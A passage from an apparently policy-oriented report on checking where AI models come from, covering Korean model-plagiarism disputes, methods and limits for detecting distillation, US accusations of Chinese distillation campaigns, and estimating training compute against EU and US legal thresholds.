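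Upstage responded the next day with a public session, streamed online, for about 70 officials and industry figures. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, disclosed training logs and checkpoints. He also said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's tokenizer, or 41%, were in GLM's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share over 70%. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, he said the LayerNorm weights in question made up about 0.0004% of the model.

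On 3 January, Ko apologised for publicising the claim before checking it further. The science ministry later confirmed that Upstage had met the requirements to design and train its own model.

### Why 96.8% meant so little

Kim compared the accusation to opening two English dictionaries and pointing out that their contents are similar. His objection is mathematically sound. Unlike most weights, LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so the products in the cosine formula can't cancel, and even unrelated models can have high cosine similarity.

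Take two unrelated lists of n numbers, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Because the lists are unrelated, the average product of two numbers at the same position is the product of the means, 1 × 1 = 1. The average square in either list is the mean squared plus the variance, 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. The cosine similarity is therefore about

n ÷ (√(1.04n) × √(1.04n)) = 1 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.96

A standard deviation of 0.182 would give 0.968, the figure in the accusation, and 0.1 would give 0.99.

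The remedy is to subtract each list's mean before comparing, which gives the Pearson correlation. Ko's own company did this in a later re-analysis, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi (an unrelated Microsoft model) and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 (a known descendant of GLM) and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

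Each LayerNorm list has 4,096 numbers, so chance alone produces correlations of around 0.016. GLM had a higher cosine similarity to a model nobody had accused than to Solar.

Sionic AI rightly adds that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question. Reordering a stolen model's dimensions would also leave the cosine similarity high and push the correlation to zero. Reordering wouldn't change the average weight, which was 0.3 to 0.4 for Solar and about 1.0 for GLM, but a careful forger could rescale the weights too. The training logs and checkpoints were therefore important evidence, although looking at them in a public session is a weaker check than repeating some of the training steps.

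### Naver's vision encoder

Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, faced an accusation that was harder to rebut. Its model, described in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), can read images as well as text. A separate network called a vision encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, which the model converts for its language part. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reports an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.5% between the weights of Naver's encoder and those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL.

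The figure is close to the one in the accusation against Upstage, but it covers the encoder's weights and not just its LayerNorm settings. Most of an encoder's weights are in matrices with both positive and negative entries, so two independently trained encoders should have a similarity close to zero. Naver acknowledged that it had used Qwen's encoder and weights, and said it had chosen them for compatibility although it had comparable technology of its own.

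The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January. In the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a vice minister said that a team had to start from initialised weights and train them itself. Naver had disclosed in its technical report that it used existing weights for its video and audio encoders. The vice minister said that using outside encoders was common, but that Naver had kept the weights frozen, meaning it hadn't trained them further.

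The decision was defensible, but the rule was unclear. AJP notes that the project guidelines required domestic design and pre-training but didn't explicitly rule out all external components. Kan and colleagues say that the government decided how the rule applied to auxiliary parts only after the teams had submitted their models. The emphasis on frozen weights also leaves a gap. If Naver had fine-tuned the encoder a little, a weight test would still have shown that it descended from Qwen's, but the ministry's objection would have been weaker. The ministry promised to make the standard more specific by scoring teams on how much of the training they did themselves. In June 2026, Naver announced its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

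Critics also accused Upstage and another team, SK Telecom, of using Chinese companies' inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Both teams replied that this code is separate from the model. That is a good answer to a claim that a model was built from another model's weights, because borrowed software can run independently trained weights. The ministry treated the complaints about attribution as an ethical matter and let both teams continue.

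### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

An earlier dispute ended less clearly. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in the attention matrices for each layer of both models. Across layers, the two models' values had a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir, who recount the case, say that unrelated models usually score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and that derived models score above 0.9.

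Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis later disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. That comparison makes 0.927 more suspicious than Upstage's 96.8%, which was ordinary for unrelated models. But a curve with one point per layer contains far less information than the weights, and two developers could get similar curves by making similar design choices. Matching individual neurons, as Zhu and colleagues do, would be a stronger test of whether Pangu inherited Qwen's weights.

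## Can you tell whether a model was trained on another model's outputs?

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Comparing the two models' weights won't detect this if the developer copied only the teacher's text. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A weight comparison should identify Qwen or Llama as the parent of each, but it would not show that R1 was the teacher.

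Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A regulator may object if the provider had no right to use the teacher's outputs. It may also object if the teacher learned from data that the rules forbid, because some of that knowledge can pass to the student.

### How distillation through an interface works

The developer sends the teacher many prompts and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if the interface shows it. After discarding bad answers, the developer fine-tunes the student to predict the rest, token by token. Even a small number of answers can improve the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, on about 1,000 maths answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 38% to 51%.

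Only text passes from the teacher to the student, which keeps its own size, tokenizer and architecture. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic form of distillation, in which the student also learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to possible answers. Commercial interfaces usually return only finished text, so an investigator has to look for traces of that text in the student's predictions.

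### Names, style and shared quirks

A chatbot introducing itself as a rival product is weak evidence of distillation, though people sometimes accuse developers on this basis. Many web pages quote ChatGPT introducing itself, so a model can learn the phrase from ordinary web text, and a careful developer who did distill a rival's model would delete such lines before training.

A product's answers may even come directly from a rival's model. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's Claude models over ten days and showed customers the answers. Anyone who tested Kimi through its interface in that period might have been testing Claude, so a regulator should test downloaded weights when it can.

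Similar wording is not much better evidence. Rawat and colleagues examined seven public models known to have been trained on R1's answers, and gave each detection method a list of ten candidate teachers. Counting the phrases a model shared with each candidate identified R1 in only about a third of cases.

A rare mistake that two models share is stronger evidence of a link between them, and the *Stemma* test uses such mistakes to detect models built from another model's weights. But a model trained on another's outputs might also copy its mistakes, so shared errors alone may not distinguish distillation from reuse of weights.

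Rawat and colleagues found a quirk of this kind in OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of letters and symbols. They made two versions of o1's answers, one with the original characters and one with codes in place of the non-ASCII ones, and measured how much more the accused model preferred the originals than an earlier version of the same model did. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models they had trained on o1's answers. It was close to zero for most models they didn't expect to have learned from o1, but one of these, Gemma 3 12B, reached 0.037. They used only 100 prompts, and they treat the quirk as a cue that isn't sufficient on its own.

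### Watermarks in the teacher's text

The teacher's provider can prepare better evidence in advance by watermarking its answers with a slight preference for "green" words, which it chooses with a secret key. It can then look for the same preference in a student with nothing more than text from the student. If a share g of the words in ordinary text is green, and the student's text has G green words out of n, the excess in standard deviations is

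z = (G − g × n) ÷ √(g × (1 − g) × n)

Suppose half of ordinary words are green, and a student's 10,000 words include 5,200 green ones. Then z = 200 ÷ 50 = 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 cases. The formula treats each word as a separate draw, so the tester should count repeated phrases only once.

The provider must also have chosen the key before testing it on the student's text. If it tried 30,000 keys on that text, it would expect to find one that matched this well by chance. Depositing the key with a regulator before releasing the teacher would remove that suspicion.

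Rawat and colleagues also cite research showing that further training can often weaken or remove watermarks. A positive result shows that the student learned from the teacher's text, but not who collected that text, because customers post a chatbot's answers on the web. The provider could narrow this down by using a separate watermark key for accounts it finds suspicious.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

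Without a watermark, an investigator can ask which candidate teacher's answers the accused model finds most probable. Rawat and colleagues show that this usually fails if the investigator has only the student. If an earlier version from the same line is available, the investigator can measure how far the model has moved towards each candidate since then. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a few hundred public prompts, which need not be the ones the developer used.
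2. Collect each candidate teacher's answers to them.
3. Calculate the loss of the accused model and of the earlier version on every answer.
4. Name the candidate with the highest average score, where

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the accused model

Suppose the accused model has a loss of 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 0.6 on teacher B's, while an earlier version had losses of 1.3 and 0.65. The loss fell by 0.4 on A's answers and by only 0.05 on B's, so the model has mostly learned to predict A's. The final loss alone would point to B, because B's answers were already easy for the earlier version to predict. Membership tests use a reference model for the same reason, to account for text that is easy to predict without having trained on it.

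To test the method, the researchers distilled three teachers into four small models, using two sets of maths and reasoning prompts. They kept the 19 students that had improved and gave each method four candidates. This is how often several methods named the right teacher:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B was the teacher | Qwen3-8B was the teacher | GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
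| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shared phrases | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Student's loss | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Student's loss, adjusted with zlib | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss compared with the earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A method that named Llama every time would do exactly as well as the zlib score.

The comparison worked even when the student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers, and when the investigator's prompts were about programming but the developer's were about maths. It also identified R1, out of ten candidate teachers, as the teacher of all seven real models, although the researchers didn't know the full training procedures.

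The method's accuracy can depend on the choice of earlier version. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama, replacing the earlier version with one that had not been trained to follow instructions cut accuracy from 100% to 0% when GPT-OSS was the teacher. Unusual prompting can also hide a teacher. When Llama was prompted to write in a special format for the distillation, the method identified it as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's own writing raised this to three.

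The method's most serious weakness is that it failed for all the real models when the researchers removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers. Many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so an outside investigator would often lack the full reasoning. The teacher's provider has it and could run the test itself.

### Was there a teacher at all?

A method that picks the best match from a list will return a teacher even for a model that had none. Rawat and colleagues therefore conclude that distillation occurred only if the top candidate's score exceeds the second's by more than a threshold on two separate sets of prompts, with the same candidate scoring highest on both.

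The right threshold depends on the teacher. The threshold that worked best on the students trained for the study was right in 85.5% of cases for those students, but in only 53.6% for the real models. With a threshold set using other known students of R1, the method detected six of the seven real R1 students. It made no false accusations when R1 was removed from the list of candidates, but with only seven models, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 35%.

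The method did much worse with an unfamiliar teacher. When the researchers set the threshold without using any of a teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the list, the method named the wrong teacher for five of 19 students. An investigator who leaves the real teacher off the list may therefore accuse the wrong company. The method also detected only one of Llama's seven students, because a teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning leaves a fainter trace.

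A provider that suspects distillation can partly solve the threshold problem by fine-tuning some open-weight models on its own model's answers and measuring the resulting lead. An importing regulator would probably need the provider's help to do this.

### Results for QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also tested three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Compared with a preview version from November 2024, it had moved much further towards DeepSeek-R1 than towards any other candidate teacher. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two versions, so QwQ-32B could have been trained on its outputs.

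For R1, the highest-ranked candidates included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. R1 also strongly preferred o1's unusual characters, with a gap of 0.94, more than ten times the gap for any student known to have learned from o1, so something other than distillation may have contributed. The earlier version in this comparison, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is much smaller and may have been worse at handling such characters. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, employs one of the researchers and helped fund the work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

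The researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with a different design. The method ranked R1 and the QwQ preview as the most likely teachers. It ranked o1 low, even though o1 is a plausible teacher because OpenAI made both it and GPT-OSS. The researchers think the method underrates o1 because o1's reasoning is hidden, and they call the conclusion highly uncertain.

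### False alarms from shared text

R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1, so a model that resembles R1 might have learned from R1, from o1, or from neither directly. People have posted a lot of chatbot text online since late 2022, and any developer that scrapes the web collects some of it. So a model can have trained on many ChatGPT answers even if its developer never had an OpenAI account.

Training on the same text can make models surprisingly similar. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely continuations, read from a layer near the output. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of continuations on both lists by the number on either list. Pairs trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their known parents and 0.22 for unrelated pairs. The first two averages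 come from only three pairs each, but models that other organisations had trained on the same data, with different tokenizers and even a different architecture, were also much more alike than unrelated models.

Comparing a model with its earlier version removes part of this effect. If both versions learned from the same web pages, the pages lower the loss of both, and their effect cancels out in the comparison. But developers usually train a new version on a newer copy of the web, which contains more text from recent chatbots. The new version can then become more similar to a popular chatbot without any distillation.

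A model could also plausibly test positive because its developer fine-tuned it on a shared dataset that someone else had assembled from a chatbot's answers, since the signal appeared after 32 answers when all the training examples came from one teacher. Rawat and colleagues leave open which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them.

A positive result may therefore correctly indicate that the student learned from the teacher's text, but it cannot show that the student's provider secretly collected that text. To show that, an accuser needs evidence of what the provider did.

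### The dispute over Kimi K3

Most of the public accusations in 2026 rested on that kind of evidence. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks on their own models the same month.

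The US government took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo blaming actors based mostly in China for large campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

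On 22 July, Kratsios made the more specific accusation on X that Moonshot had covertly distilled US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its new model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

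If Xian's dates are right, Moonshot can't have used answers from the public version of Fable for most of K3's pre-training. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, but the rest of its training took only about nine. Collecting answers can also be fast. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, although it would have had little time to test the result. The objection makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but it does not rule out distillation.

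On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the charge in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

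According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes a campaign that supplied the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and lists GPT-5 among the campaign's targets. But R1 came out more than six months before GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers could have contributed only to later updates or other models.

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Writing in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li also complained that the advisory provided no evidence.

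### What access logs can show

The most detailed public evidence comes from the teacher's side. A provider records which account sent each request, from which internet address, how the customer paid and what the request said. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic attributed the February campaigns partly by matching internet addresses, information attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Anthropic's September report gives totals for five companies:

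| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Large numbers of requests don't prove that a company trained a model on the answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude in one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot showed its own customers some of Claude's answers.

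We can learn more about the purpose of the requests from their content. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If the logs show this, they are direct evidence of what SenseTime was doing, and much harder to explain away than heavy traffic.

Investigators who rely on logs can also blame the wrong company or miss one that trained on the model's outputs. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. Anthropic also alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. A company that did only this would not appear in Claude's logs as a customer, though its model might still show signs of distillation.

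Anthropic has published its totals, its conclusions and a description of each campaign, but not the logs, which contain customers' private data. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company that competes with the ones it accuses. Anthropic's report also gives little support to the claim about Fable. According to the report, only one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only such case it describes is an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. Its account of Moonshot's campaign names only one Claude model, Opus.

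There is less evidence from K3, the accused model. Rawat and colleagues published results for QwQ, R1 and GPT-OSS, but neither Anthropic's report nor the press accounts of the advisory mention a test of K3. Their method would also have trouble with this case because Fable and Opus probably write in similar ways, so even a clear sign of Claude in K3 might not show which of the two it came from.

Anthropic could make a much stronger case by combining its logs with a test of K3. Claude generates text partly at random, so it would usually answer the same prompt differently a second time. For a random sample of the answers that Moonshot allegedly collected, Anthropic could generate a second answer with the same version of Claude and the same settings, then compare the probabilities K3 assigns to the two. K3 would tend to assign the collected answers a higher probability if it had trained on them,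 but would be equally likely to rank either answer higher if it had only learned Claude's style from the web. In that second case, the collected answer would rank higher in about 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the chance of it ranking higher in 560 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The test would require K3's token probabilities. It might also need far more than 1,000 pairs, because training on a text only once has little effect on the probabilities a model assigns to it. The test could fail if Moonshot had rewritten the answers before training. But an independent auditor could run it without publishing any customer's conversations.

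## Can training compute be worked out from the finished model?

A provider that trains on a stronger model's answers may need less computation of its own to build a capable model, which matters under laws that add duties above a compute threshold. A provider near the threshold has a reason to report a figure just below it, and a regulator in an importing country may have only the model to check that figure against.

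### Why laws use compute thresholds

Laws on dangerous models would ideally regulate what the models can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons to use training compute instead, meaning the number of operations used to train a model. More training compute has generally produced more capable models. A provider can estimate the amount before training starts, and companies that rent out chips could help check it. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

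EU law uses three compute tests, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain:

- A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A model that can only play chess doesn't count, even if its training took ten times as much.
- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this.
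- A company that modifies another provider's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

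### Two formulas

The first way to estimate training compute is to count the operations that the model's design requires. When a model reads a token, each weight it uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how the loss depends on each weight and on the numbers passed between layers. Each of these two calculations takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so training needs six operations per weight for every token:

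training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because in many large models, called "mixtures of experts", each token passes through only a few of the many separate blocks of weights (the experts) in a layer. Text that the provider uses twice counts twice. The formula ignores the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

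The second way is to multiply the capacity of the chips by how long they ran:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough details, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

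### What a regulator can read from open weights

| Term | Can a regulator get it from an open-weight model? |
| --- | --- |
| Active parameters | Yes, from the weights and the configuration file |
| Training tokens | No |
| Peak speed of the chips | Only from the manufacturer's data sheet, once the provider has named the chip and the number format |
| Number of chips, time and utilisation | No |

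The number of training tokens can't be guessed from a model's size. In the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for general-purpose models. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about 11 times as many as the larger model.

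A regulator with only a paid account is worse off still, since providers of closed models rarely disclose even the number of parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to fill in both formulas. Its December 2024 technical report gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion training tokens, and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

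An outsider can check the 37 billion. According to the model's configuration file, 58 of its layers contain experts, and each token passes through nine experts per layer. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million weights in all. The active experts therefore have 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion weights, and the rest of the model adds about 14 billion. The first formula then gives

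6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is a third of the EU threshold for systemic risk. Somebody who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and put V3 far above the threshold.

The chip-hours provide a cross-check. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.664 million chip-hours, at 3,600 seconds each, gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers, which would put utilisation at 35%, well within the usual range. But DeepSeek did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high and the utilisation only 17%. That is slightly low but still plausible, because the usual range comes from research published in 2022, before 8-bit training was common.

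This shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. A provider that trained the same model on 59.2 trillion tokens, using 10.7 million chip-hours, would have used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which is above the EU threshold. If it divided both the token count and the chip-hours by four, it would report V3's figures, and the utilisation would still be 35%. The cross-check can expose a provider that misreports one number by a large factor, so it is better at catching careless errors than deliberate deception.

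Even if the regulator knew the size of the cluster, it would still need to know how long the chips ran. At the reported speed, 2,048 chips complete V3's pre-training in 54 days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 165. Verifying the running time might require hardware that records its own use.

Uncertainty about the number of training tokens also affects companies that adapt a model. A company that accepts DeepSeek's figures could train V3 on another 4.9 trillion tokens before it reached a third of the original compute. If DeepSeek had kept the token count secret and the company could not estimate it, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would allow only about 150 billion tokens.

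### What counts as training compute

Even a provider with perfect logs must decide which operations to count. For the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission counts only computation that directly updates the weights. For 10²⁵, it generally counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. It treats all operations equally, whatever their number format.

The provider may choose its own method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ without exceeding the allowance. If the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, the model could be on either side of the threshold. Adding 30% to V3's estimate gives only 4.3 × 10²⁴, so it isn't a borderline case.

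The average gap between the two formulas is larger than this allowance, so a provider near the threshold might get below it by choosing the formula that gives the lower estimate. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about whether training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated. They would leave it out, because a provider can reuse the text to train other models and an auditor can't reliably tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. They acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count towards the total.

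The Commission's guidelines mostly follow the recital. If the synthetic data isn't public, the provider must count the computation that generated it, including text it later threw away. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the model doesn't have to work backwards. Suppose a provider uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 20 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training. These are the totals under three possible rules:

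| Rule | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out synthetic data, as Erben and colleagues propose | 7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Count only the text the provider kept | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Count all the generated text, as the guidelines require | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The weights would be the same in all three cases, and also if the provider had used a public synthetic dataset, which the guidelines exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A regulator therefore can't apply the EU's definition without knowing where the data came from.

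### Distillation, reused models and discarded runs

Distillation creates the largest gap between the compute the rules count and the compute behind a model's abilities. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, distil it into a student using 10²⁴ FLOP, and sell only the student. The student would fall below the systemic-risk threshold even if it kept most of the teacher's ability, although the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

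If the teacher model belongs to a competitor, the student model's provider should still count the computation used to generate the private answers the student was trained on. But the provider usually can't calculate it, because it doesn't know how many active parameters the competitor's model has. Tests for distillation may identify the teacher, but they don't measure how much text it generated.

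The guidelines are stricter about reused weights. A provider that starts from an existing model, or merges several, must add the compute that went into them. Merging three separately trained models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues also add up the compute of merged models. But when a provider uses existing models as a starting point, for example as the experts in a larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest existing one, because combining models tends to add less ability than their total compute suggests. They recognise that a provider could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

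Reused weights also give a regulator a rare chance to learn about compute from the model itself. If a weight comparison shows that a supposedly new model descends from V3, its cumulative total must include V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever its provider reports. This is only a minimum, and it assumes DeepSeek's own figures are correct.

Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude failed experiments, reasoning that they contribute only through what developers learn from them. The boundary is hard to draw. Suppose a provider trains five versions of a model for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the best. It used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but only 3 × 10²⁴ went into the released weights. The Commission counts discarded synthetic text because the provider had to generate it to select the best samples. The same reasoning seems to apply to the four unreleased versions, though the guidelines don't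 clearly say so. If the provider instead averages the weights of the five versions, all 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts.

### Can capability scores stand in for compute?

Since more compute tends to produce more capable models, a regulator might test a model's abilities and estimate its training compute from the results. It could do this through an interface, without the provider's records.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the most direct way to see how well this would work. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

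capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the compute:

training compute = e^((capability − b) ÷ k)

To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share the same training methods. Their average estimate was 0.168. At that value, an error of 0.1 in the capability score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8. For comparison, GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 are 0.14 apart on the scale.

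The value of b creates a much larger problem because training methods keep improving. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 every year. This central estimate is very uncertain. One Llama generation implied a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. If a model matches one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train a year earlier, the best guess is that it took 1.7 × 10²⁴, but it could have taken anything from 2 × 10²³, which is well below the systemic-risk threshold, to 10²⁵, which is right at it.

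Ho and colleagues also left distilled models out of this calculation, because a student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. An importing regulator can't exclude distilled models unless it knows which ones they are.

Later training weakens the relationship further. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good answers, which can greatly improve its abilities without repeating pre-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores that Anthropic calculated for OpenAI's models on its own version of an index based on this kind of scale. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, although their loss after pre-training was almost identical. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3. A regulator that estimated compute from the scores would put o3 above GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5's lower loss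 suggests that it used more compute in pre-training.

Scores can still help a regulator decide whom to question. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The provider may have under-reported its compute, distilled a stronger model, or found a better training method, and the regulator would need the provider's records to tell which.

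### Anthropic's correction of outside estimates

Outsiders estimating a closed model's training compute have to guess nearly every term in both formulas. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that such guesses about the company's models had typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

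One forecaster's response shows how such errors arise. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that Anthropic spent 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training its Claude Opus 4 models, partly by working out what size of model would fit Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he revised his assumptions:

| | Earlier guess | New guess |
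| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
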